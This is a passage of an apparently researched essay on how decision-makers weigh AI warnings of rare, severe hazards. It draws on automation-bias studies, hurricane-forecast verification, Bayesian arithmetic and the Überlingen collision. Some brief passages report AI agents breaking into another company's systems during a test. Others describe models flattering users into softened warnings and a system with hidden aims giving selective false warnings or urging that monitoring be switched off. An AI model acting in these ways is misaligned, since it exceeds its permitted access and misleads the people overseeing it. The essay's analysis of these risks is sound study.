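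| Share of reports that are real | Fixed per month at 8 hours a fix | Fixed per month at 2 hours a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 14.1 |

When only 5% of reports describe real flaws, maintainers spend most of their time checking reports, and better accuracy more than doubles the number of fixes. This was roughly curl's position when it stopped paying rewards for reports. Once 30% are real, tripling the accuracy adds less than one fix a month if each fix takes eight hours. Cutting the time per fix to two hours helps far more. Accuracy and ready-made patches also make each other more useful, because a patch helps only if the flaw exists.

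So distrust does not seem to be the main limit on the response to good reports. Maintainers answered most of Anthropic's reports, and some asked for the unchecked ones in bulk. Distrust still matters because reports from unknown senders take up the same maintainers' time, and exaggerated severity ratings make the good reports harder to prioritize.

A lack of capacity is the better explanation, but it affects senders as well as recipients. If a seven-person team spent two days on each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has sent reports, the work would take more than five working years. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout took about ten hours to find 312 candidate flaws in networking software and about 80 more hours to check them, which left 99 confirmed.

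AI systems may take over some of the checking. GitHub's code-review tool uses several models to examine a proposed change and another to check their findings against the rest of the code. In GitHub's experiments, 75% of the comments from one version pointed to real problems. Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026) quotes GitHub's claim that customers who had AI-suggested fixes cleared old security alerts at four times the rate of those who relied on people alone. GitHub sells the product, and customers who turn on such a feature may already be more determined to clear their backlogs.

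Most of the help that AI companies have offered is money or access to models. They and other technology firms have pledged $12.5 million to help maintainers cope with the reports, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes $4 million in donations and a new fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for drafting patches, but they can also pay for finding more flaws, and they do not give volunteers more time to decide whether a patch is safe to accept.

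That decision takes time because a patch can fix one flaw and introduce another, or break something that users depend on, and the maintainer who accepts it will have to deal with the consequences. Users also have work to do after a fix is released. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Java, the software that runs many business applications. On 17 November, the researchers who had found it announced that word of it had leaked, and Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same afternoon. Every organisation with an affected server then had to replace its copy of Java wherever it was installed, including inside packaged applications that its scanning tools would not flag.

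## Do findings on everyday alerts carry over to rare, severe hazards?

Most of the evidence on how people respond to automated warnings comes from frequent, low-stakes ones sent to front-line staff. A software maintainer who mishandles one report of a flaw, for example, will get another next week. The sponsor of a large engineering project, who pays for it and can stop it, may receive one grave warning in a career, such as a language model's report that a chemical plant's design has a flaw that could release toxic gas over a nearby town. Some of the differences between these situations make the sponsor more likely to heed a warning, and others make dismissal more likely.

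### One warning and no track record

Decision-makers are mostly more likely to heed warnings about a hazard if it is rare. A sponsor who has never had such a warning cannot be tired of them and has not seen the system err, and seeing an algorithm err turned Dietvorst and colleagues' participants against it. But rarity also means that the organisation has no routine for responding, which may be part of why OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue.

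The lack of feedback favours dismissal in the long run. A sponsor who halts the plant never learns whether it would have failed, while one who carries on will usually see nothing go wrong. If 20 sponsors each ignored a warning that had a 0.5% chance of being true, there would be a 90% chance that none of them came to harm, in which case all 20 would remember a false alarm. They would learn to ignore such warnings even if every one had been worth acting on. People also can't easily adjust to how reliable the warnings are, because nobody sees enough of them to learn how often they are true.

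### A sponsor with a stake in going on

Decision-makers are more likely to dismiss a warning when stopping is expensive. This is partly reasonable, since under the cost-loss rule an expensive precaution needs a more probable hazard. But people who run costly projects also resist bad news for worse reasons, which researchers who study information technology projects call the deaf effect. *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms* recounts that Keil and Robey coined the term in 1999 for people in authority who "turn a deaf ear to signs of trouble". They had interviewed auditors who warned that a project was failing, and whom managers then ignored or, in some cases, fired.

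*Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings* (2012), a doctoral thesis, set out to explain why managers ignore risk warnings even from a credible source such as an internal auditor. Credibility does help, though. In a laboratory study by Cuellar and colleagues, participants who found the auditor more credible thought the warning more relevant, and those who thought it more relevant were more inclined to stop the project.

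In *Collaborative partner or opponent*, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) argue that decision-makers are more likely to heed a messenger they see as a partner than one they see as an opponent. A sponsor might see a model as a partner if their own engineers chose it, and the same model as an opponent if a regulator used it, but nobody seems to have tested this. The hazard in these studies was also usually a wasted budget, a loss the organisation itself bears. If the danger is to a town, the sponsor may feel more responsible or may bear less of the loss.

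AI can sway senior people. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The study tested forecasts, not responses to warnings, but it suggests that a sponsor who wants to continue might ask a second chatbot about the first one's warning and come away reassured.

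### A warning in the form of an argument

A language model's warning comes with reasons, which favours heeding if the sponsor's engineers can check them against the drawings.

People can find an argument convincing without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, after discussing it with another person, or without advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots shared more facts and gave more reasons. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. Since human advice did not change donations either, the result may reflect how settled people's views on giving are. A sponsor who has defended a project for years may have an equally settled view of it.

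Participants also rated the chatbots as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter or agree with the user. A fixed alert stays the same when a doctor gets annoyed with it, but a sponsor who keeps objecting to a model's warning might get the model to soften it, and would then have a written reassurance to show the board.

### How informative the warning has to be

A sponsor who gets one warning can't count how many earlier ones were true. They have to judge how much this warning should change their mind, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

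odds of a flaw after the warning = odds before × (chance of this warning if the flaw is real / chance of this warning if the project is sound)

The ratio in brackets measures how informative the warning is. Suppose that experts put the chance of a catastrophic flaw in a plant like this one at 1 in 10,000. If the warning is 50 times as likely when the flaw is real as when it isn't, the chance rises to about 0.5%. If the ratio is 2, the chance rises to about 0.02%. With the same $10 million cost of stopping and $10 billion loss as before, the threshold is 0.1%, which corresponds to a ratio of about ten, so the sponsor should halt in the first case and carry on in the second.

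Two people who agree about the plant, the stakes and the arithmetic can therefore disagree about halting, because they disagree about how reliable the model's warning is. If the model would spot such a flaw half the time, a ratio of 50 means that it would raise the same warning about one sound project in 100, and a ratio of two means one in four. The sceptical sponsor suspects that a model asked to look for dangers will find one in almost any design. That suspicion is reasonable, because Claude rated about nine in ten of the software flaws in Garrity's comparison as high or critical.

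They may also disagree about the chance of a flaw before the warning, since a new kind of plant has no record of failures. The table gives the chance of a flaw after the warning.

| Chance of a flaw before the warning | Warning 2 times likelier if flaw is real | 10 times likelier | 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
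| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8% |

Even the weak warning justifies a halt if the hazard's probability before the warning is 1 in 1,000, but the strong warning does not if that probability is 1 in 100,000. A sponsor who has promised the board that the plant is safe will probably start with a probability near the top of the table.

People may also fail to use the ratio when they know it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose a pension portfolio, received an AI system's recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Most participants (81%) revised, and nearly all of those moved in the recommended direction, but only about half as far as the system suggested. The paper also cites earlier work in which the weight people put on an algorithm's prediction depended only weakly on how informative that prediction was compared with their own.

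Whether moving halfway is enough to halt the plant depends on whether the sponsor thinks about small probabilities in percentage points or in multiples. In percentage points, halfway from 0.01% to 0.5% is about 0.26%, which is well above the threshold. In multiples, halfway to a fiftyfold increase is about a sevenfold increase, which gives 0.07%, below the threshold. The sponsor also cannot follow half of a recommendation, as an investor can, because the plant is either running or not.

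### National-security decisions

The closest experiments on AI advice about danger concern the military. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The experiment varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

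Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After adjustment for other differences, the chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% in the middle of the range, and fell to 16% for people with the most. So a sponsor who has used a chatbot but does not know how such systems fail might be more open to its warning than an engineer who knows.

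Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate at which participants switched by only 1.7 percentage points. This is a poor sign for the sponsor's decision, which depends almost entirely on how well the model has been tested.

The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 53% correct in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer, so some of what looks like automation bias here was sensible. About half of the advice would have contradicted a guess, so people changed their answer in fewer than half of those cases.

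Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When an algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, against 18% for the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. This behavior fits the reliability view, and the results suggest that training can produce it. However, the cadets took part three years after the public did, and they were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice.

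Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high. They analysed about as many trials as there were easier rounds with an AI adviser, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

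Neither experiment closely resembles the sponsor's decision. Horowitz and Kahn chose the task because fairly junior personnel would do it, "rather than elites working in the White House". Enemy aircraft were not rare, and participants lost nothing by changing an answer. Other research has surveyed senior people, but only about their attitudes. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted AI in strategic decisions more when it was precise, when it served non-lethal purposes under some human control, and when international bodies oversaw its use. The meta-analyses of algorithm aversion found that stated trust does not reliably predict behaviour.

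### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre, judged the report false. He waited for other evidence instead of passing the warning up as real, and none came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

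Petrov's reasons fit the calculation above. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five was unlikely in an attack but quite possible if the new and imperfect system had malfunctioned. The report was therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. The system's confidence could not rule out a fault, because a fault might produce a confident report too.

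This case does not show that people should generally doubt a machine's warning of catastrophe. If Petrov's superiors had believed the report, they might have launched missiles of their own, which could have killed millions and would not have stopped any already on their way. Halting a plant, by contrast, is expensive, but the sponsor can restart it. Doubting the machine has also been disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 for a threat and shot it down, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, as Kahn and colleagues note. In 2003, however, Patriot missile crews relied on automated settings that misidentified friendly aircraft, and three people died in two accidents.

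Petrov's decision to wait for corroboration applies to the sponsor's case better than his doubt does, because a sponsor can commission an independent review. If the sceptical sponsor is right and the chance of a flaw is 0.02%, carrying on means an expected loss of $2 million. A review that could reliably find the flaw before the plant opened would be worth almost that much. The sponsor who believes the warning should prefer the same review to an immediate halt, provided that it costs less than the halt and finishes in time. The two sponsors can therefore agree on a review even if they disagree about whether to trust the AI system, unless the danger is too close for a review.

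### What a direct test would involve

No published experiment appears to have given executives, officials or research funders an AI system's warning that a project of theirs might be catastrophic. The nearest work on funding is about selecting proposals. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared a language model with a simpler method based on word frequencies in screening 959 proposals to a national programme. The two disagreed on 314 proposals, nearly a third, and in 220 of those cases the language model rejected a proposal that the simpler method kept. Funders may also be screening proposals for danger without publishing what their reviewers do with the results. If tools for that purpose disagreed as often, a reviewer who disliked a warning could usually hope to find another tool that did not raise it.

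A direct test would recruit people who control project budgets. Some would choose a fictional project to fund, and others would take over one that somebody else had chosen. They would receive a bonus if the project was completed and a much larger penalty if it failed catastrophically. Later, they would receive a detailed report of a possible catastrophic flaw. The researchers would randomly vary whether the report came from an AI system or a human engineer, and whether that source had raised similar warnings about one in 100 sound projects or one in four. Participants would estimate the chance of a flaw before and after reading the report, then decide whether to continue, pay for a review or halt the project.

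The two estimates would show how informative each participant thought the warning was. If participants ignored the source's record, they would not be responding to its reliability. If those who had chosen the project halted less often than those who inherited it, their stake in it would be a likely cause. Some might put the chance of a flaw above the threshold and carry on anyway, and making the warning more credible would not help with them. About 90 people for each version of the record would be enough to detect a rise in halting from 30% to 50%, and Parra-Moyano and colleagues managed to recruit nearly 300 managers and executives.

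Participants in an experiment would have only a bonus at stake, whereas real decisions can put careers or whole towns at risk. A research funder could come closer to real conditions by running a model on every proposal and showing reviewers the warnings for a random half. A separate safety panel would read all the warnings and step in where necessary. If one proposal in 1,000 were dangerous, a programme of 959 proposals would contain about one. The trial could therefore measure how reviewers respond to warnings, but it would need many years to show whether they stop the right projects.

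## How an AI warning could earn credibility

Two sponsors who disagree about halting a chemical plant may differ only in how often they think the AI system raises false warnings about sound designs. Good evidence could settle that question, which a developer cannot do just by calling the system reliable. In hurricane forecasting, for example, American forecasters first used AI models live in 2025 and had built one into their standard tools by the next season.

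### A published track record

One way for an AI warning system to earn credibility is to run silently alongside current practice. Nobody acts on its warnings, and someone later checks them against what happened. If people did act on them, their accuracy would be harder to judge. When a doctor treats a patient after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

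The US National Hurricane Center has scored its own forecasts for decades. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain how. Every six hours during a storm, the centre forecasts its position and peak wind for up to five days ahead. After the season, staff measure how far each forecast fell from the storm's actual position, and do the same for the computer models that forecasters consult. They compare models only on forecasts that all of them made, so no model gains by missing the difficult ones. They also score a crude baseline, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms:

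skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the Atlantic in 2025, the baseline's three-day forecasts missed by an average of 294 nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). An AI model from Google DeepMind missed by 67, a skill of 77%, and the centre's official forecast missed by 81, a skill of 72%. The table gives average errors in nautical miles. GFS is the US government's physics-based global weather model.

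| Region and range | DeepMind | Official forecast | GFS | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 26.4 | 31.1 | 46.0 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 66.5 | 81.4 | 128.6 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 173.1 | 168.5 | 362.3 | 59 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.5 | 27.3 | 30.0 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 45.3 | 52.6 | 78.2 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 87.3 | 111.9 | 159.1 | 49 |

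DeepMind's model compared less well with the official forecast on wind strength. Three days out, both missed by 14.6 knots in the Atlantic, and the model missed by more in the eastern Pacific (12.9 knots against 10.5).

The trial was not wholly silent. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the centre tested the AI models with its partners before forecasters began consulting them during the season. The official forecasts may therefore owe some of their accuracy to the model they were compared with. Hogsett also says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the 2025 figures for storm tracks do not support this.

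DeepMind's model kept its lead in forecasting storm tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, in which the model beat the official track forecast by as much as 30% at five days. The Atlantic sample is small, since WPTV's *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane* (2026) counts only ten named storms there all year, against 20 in the eastern Pacific. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to have similar errors, so 59 forecasts provide far fewer than 59 independent tests.

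A good record was enough for forecasters, who see the results of their forecasts every day, to give the model weight without knowing how it reached its answers. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, said in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre added the model in 2026 to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models' forecasts.

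A good record on one measure doesn't show skill on others, though. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that an AI model from the European weather centre forecast the tracks of storms very well in 2025 but showed no skill in forecasting their strength. Average error also doesn't measure how steady forecasts are. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, had the smallest errors overall but swung back and forth between runs, while the centre changed its forecast gradually. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials order evacuations based on them. A system that raised an alarm on Monday, withdrew it on Tuesday and raised it again on Wednesday might have a good average and still be very hard to act on.

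### Silent running for rare hazards

A weather forecaster learns within five days whether a forecast was right, and so can build a track record. Nobody can build one for warnings that a plant will release toxic gas over a town. But even without a disaster, a silent trial, which records the system's warnings without issuing them, can measure how often it warns about sound designs.

Nearly all existing plants are sound, so a developer could estimate the system's false-alarm rate by running it on the designs of 300 of them. If it flagged three, the rate would be about 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 3%. Engineers could estimate how often it catches real flaws by adding known flaws to copies of the designs. If it found half of them, a warning would be about 50 times as likely for a flawed design as for a sound one. At a 3% false-alarm rate, the ratio would still be about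 17, and the sponsor in the earlier example needed only about ten to justify a halt.

The planted flaws are the weak point, because engineers may plant flaws that are easier to find than the ones real designers overlook, and a developer that chooses the test designs could pick ones from the system's training data. Somebody must also have the authority to disclose the warnings, in case one of the three is true.

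### Evidence the recipient can check

Decision-makers don't have to trust an AI system if its warning comes with evidence that engineers can test. A report of a software flaw can include an input that crashes the program. A warning about a pressure vessel can include a calculation that engineers can redo with their own figures, showing that the relief valve is too small. For some claims about software and mathematics, the system can supply a formal proof that a small, well-tested program can check step by step.

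Suppose the sceptical sponsor is right and the warning raises the chance of a flaw only from 0.01% to 0.02%. The engineers then run a test that would confirm a real flaw nine times in ten and wrongly report one that isn't there once in 1,000. If the test confirms the flaw, its probability rises to about 15%, which is 150 times the threshold for halting. If it does not, the probability drops to about 0.002%. Almost all of the change in probability comes from the test, so it hardly matters whether the system that raised the warning is good or poor, provided it pointed to the right place.

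Some hazards lend themselves to this more than others.

| Hazard | What the recipient can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Whether the program fails as described | Whether an attacker could make use of the failure |
| Design error in a plant | The calculation | Whether its assumptions fit the plant as built |
| AI agent exceeding its limits | Logs of what the agent did | What it would do next |
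| Patient getting worse | The patient's current signs and test results | Whether the decline will continue |
| Person planning violence | The messages | Whether the person means them |

The hazards at the bottom of the table depend on what a person's body or mind will do later, which no test can settle today. OpenAI's staff could read everything the Tumbler Ridge user had written and still disagree about what she would do.

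Even a perfect check tests only a specific claim. The maintainers of curl rejected reports of real bugs because nobody could use them in an attack. An AI system or its operator can also choose which facts to present, so a correct calculation that a valve is too small may leave out a second valve that would contain the release. Checking also takes the recipient's time, which is why many confirmed software flaws still await a fix.

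### Vetting by people with nothing to gain

Recipients who cannot check a warning themselves can rely on someone who can, provided that person does not profit from the answer. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims that its forecasts can give an extra day of warning. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article, describes how a University at Albany team, independent of Google, tested the company's model on cyclones around the world from June 2022 to May 2026. In forecasts one to five days ahead, the model's average error on wind speed was smaller than that of the US government's hurricane model.

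The Albany team also found faults that don't show up in averages. The model tended to forecast storms as weaker than they became, especially at longer ranges, and it underestimated sudden strengthening, which leaves people on the coast the least time to prepare. Its range of forecast wind speeds was too narrow, so the true speed fell outside it more often than it should have. Brian Tang, who led the study, pointed out that forecasters who know about such a tendency can allow for it and compare the forecast with other models and observations. This kind of vetting is more useful than a simple pass because it shows recipients which way the system is likely to be wrong.

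Evaluators can be more or less independent of a model's developer. The hurricane centre helped Google develop its DeepMind model, and Hogsett, who led the centre's adoption of AI models, left to found HurriLab, a weather technology company. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that HurriLab's analysis ranked the DeepMind model first for Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026. Nothing suggests that these ties distorted the results. Outsiders can compare the forecasts with where the storms went, and they can run the model themselves because Google has released it. They can do neither when a company publishes only its own tests of a private system.

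Vetting is slow, however. The Albany study covered an older version of the model, and it is unclear whether the newer one has the same strengths and faults. A sponsor with a week to decide may find that the only vetted version is no longer in use.

### Stated confidence

A system can also attach a probability to each warning, but this helps only if the probabilities are calibrated. Forecasts are calibrated when events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The hurricane centre also checks its own calibration. It estimates the chance that each patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm or depression, and its 664 Atlantic forecasts for the next 48 hours in 2025 were generally well calibrated. In its seven-day forecasts, disturbances given a 10% to 30% chance developed more often than those probabilities implied.

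Calibration alone does not make a warning useful. A system that gave every plant a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster could be perfectly calibrated, but a sponsor would learn nothing specific to any one plant. Calibration is also nearly impossible to test for rare hazards, because a system would have to issue about 600 warnings of a 0.5% risk before anyone could expect even three to come true.

People respond to an AI system's stated confidence whether or not it is justified. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to judge from facts such as age, job and education whether a person earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The others saw suggestions from an AI system that was right in 80% of cases, and some of them also saw the system's confidence in each suggestion. The researchers picked the 40 cases so that eight suggestions were wrong, four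 with misleadingly high confidence and four with suitably low confidence.

When the system gave a wrong suggestion with high confidence, participants who could see that confidence had 2.8 times the odds of following it, compared with those who saw only the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and the confidence was suitably low, their odds of following it were 39% lower. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so seeing the confidence did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice overall, but it did make them more willing to accept correct advice. Participants who saw the confidence scored 82.5%, compared with 78.0% for people working alone.

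Another group learned only that the system was right 80% of the time. They followed it more than people who weren't given that figure, but did not score significantly better than people working alone. A single accuracy figure gives people a reason to rely on a system but doesn't help them judge when to do so. The groups had only about 50 people each and little was at stake, but the result suggests a developer should not display a confidence score before testing its calibration.

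A standard disclaimer, such as a line saying the output may be inaccurate, gives readers little information about any particular output because it is the same for every one. Todkar (2026) reports in *The Transparency Trap* that some people took such a line as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which raised their confidence.

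The idea that a disclaimer can raise trust in an AI rests on a few written comments in a study of 52 people, not on a measured rise in trust. The disclaimer's position and prominence made no significant difference to how much participants said it had influenced them. Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the ratings probably measured something else. The idea is still plausible, and it matters for warnings because a developer who adds "this may be mistaken" to a doubtful alert as a precaution might make people trust it more.

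### Whether explanations help

The evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad is weaker than one might expect, given that bad advice should come with bad reasons. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies in which people worked with AI. It measured, in standard deviations, the difference between the pair's performance and that of whichever of the two was better alone.

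When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, the pair did worse by 0.31 (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they also learned the right answer after each case, the pair did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This is probably because feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation go with correct answers. Without feedback, an explanation may simply make the advice sound better.

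Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it at random, so studies with and without feedback may differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that experiments are needed to settle the matter. If they are right about the cause, explanations will help least with rare and severe hazards. A nurse who gets a reason with each alert can see how the patient fares and may learn over months which reasons to believe, but the sponsor of a plant gets one explanation and no outcome to check it against.

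Explanations can still work without feedback when the reader knows enough to check them. The radiologists whom Spitzer and colleagues studied were more accurate with a model's step-by-step reasoning than alone, perhaps because they could compare each step with the scan. In a study by Behzad and colleagues, explanations that told participants how often the system had been right about similar people roughly doubled the odds that they would follow correct advice. A sponsor could likewise ask how often a warning system has been right about similar plants.

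### Agreement among several models

A sponsor who doubts one model might consult three. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, because models trained on the same material are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model flags 70% of flawed designs and 10% of sound ones, so that a warning from one is seven times as likely when the flaw is real. A warning from all three would be 343 times as likely if their errors were independent, but only seven times as likely if the models always gave the same answer. The actual figure depends on how many of their false alarms have a common cause.

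| False alarms with a common cause | Chance that all three flag a sound design | How much likelier a joint warning is if the flaw is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 343 to 700 times |
| Half | 5% | 7 to 14 times |
| All | 10% | 3 to 7 times |

The lower figure in each range applies if the models find flaws independently, and the higher figure applies if they all find the same flaws. If only half of the false alarms have a common cause, three models that agree provide at most twice as much evidence as one.

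The two main physics-based forecasting systems, one American and one European, both predicted that the storm Isaias would strike farther west and at least 24 hours later than it did. The AI models placed it farther east and were closer. Someone who treated the agreement between the two physics-based systems as independent confirmation would have been confidently wrong. Hogsett values AI models partly because they make different kinds of error from the older ones. But the AI models are not fully independent, as Dan Brown of the hurricane centre notes, because they were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models.

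Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and some are trained on the output of others. A second language model is therefore a weaker check on the first than a calculation, a physical test or an engineer who has not read the warning. When the only support for a warning is that models agree, a record of each model's past errors helps. The hurricane centre's combined forecast weights its component models by past performance and corrects for their known biases, and in early September 2026 it was leading in forecasts of storm strength.

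### Reasons to doubt the source

The most obvious reason to doubt an AI warning is the developer's commercial interest. A company that sells a tool for finding hazards gains when the tool finds many. Without lying, it may set the cut-off low and count generously, which makes each warning less informative. A warning is more credible when it goes against the source's interests. If a developer's model reports a danger in the developer's own product, or in a project that pays for its services, commercial interest cannot explain the warning.

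Models also tend to produce the answers users want, which can lead to false warnings as well as false comfort. An engineer who fears for the plant and asks a model to confirm the danger may get a confirmation even if the design is sound. If the model would agree with a worried engineer half the time whether or not the design was flawed, its agreement is not evidence of a flaw. The sponsor should therefore ask to see the question as well as the answer. A better procedure is to ask the model the same neutral question about several designs, without revealing which one has raised concern.

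The third suspicion is that a system has aims of its own. This has been harder to dismiss since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems to complete a test. A long record of accurate warnings would not fully answer it, because a system with hidden aims could warn accurately until a false warning or silence served those aims. Checkable evidence is a better answer, since a calculation is right or wrong whatever the system's motive. The sponsor can also consider what the system recommends, since advice to switch off a monitoring tool or give the system wider access deserves more suspicion than advice to bring in outside engineers.

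This suspicion does more damage to silence than to alarms, since silence gives people nothing to investigate.

### Being convincing and being right

A quicker alternative to all of these methods is to let the system argue its case. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, however, chatbots seemed convincing but left donations unchanged, so the effect probably depends on the system and the setting.

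If AI systems can argue this well, being convinced by one is weak evidence that it is right. Debaters train to argue whichever side they are given. In an invented example, a clumsy advocate convinces listeners 60% of the time when right and 20% when wrong, so being convinced triples the odds that the claim is true. A brilliant advocate convinces them 90% of the time when right and 75% when wrong, so being convinced multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and listeners learn less. True claims may stay easier to defend than false ones even for an excellent advocate. But a sponsor who leaves a conversation with a model certain that the plant must close, or reassured about it, has learned less than it seems.

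Persuasion is still appropriate, because a true warning doesn't help anyone if it is ignored. The safest thing for an AI system to argue for is a check, such as a repeated calculation or an independent review. A check lets the engineers find the flaw themselves if the warning is right, and a mistaken warning costs the sponsor only the price of the review.

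## Rules and liability that compel a response

Warnings take time to earn credibility, and some decision-makers will stay unconvinced however good the evidence is. An alternative is a rule that sets the response in advance and requires people to follow it whether or not they believe the warning. Airline pilots have worked under such a rule for about two decades. Hospitals and AI companies have tried weaker versions, and courts can apply similar pressure by holding people liable for ignoring warnings.

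### How airliners avoid each other

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. The crew first hears a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic", which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

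When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". Each crew's safety therefore depends on the other crew obeying too. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that a pilot who climbs on a controller's orders when TCAS has instructed a descent defeats this coordination.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The sequence of events below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

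| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 35 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that the device says "climb"; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
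| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people die |

The Tupolev's captain had to decide which of two instructions had priority, not whether the device was wrong. His airline's operations manual gave the highest priority to air traffic control. The investigators found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew also failed to consider that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite instruction.

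Other warnings failed that night. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before the collision, but could not reach Zurich because the telephone lines were down. An audible alert sounded in the Zurich control room with 32 seconds left, and nobody noticed it. The visual alert was out of service for maintenance, which the Zurich controller did not know. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice the company's managers had tolerated for years. The investigators blamed the organisation as well as the people in the cockpit and the control room.

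### The rule and how well pilots follow it

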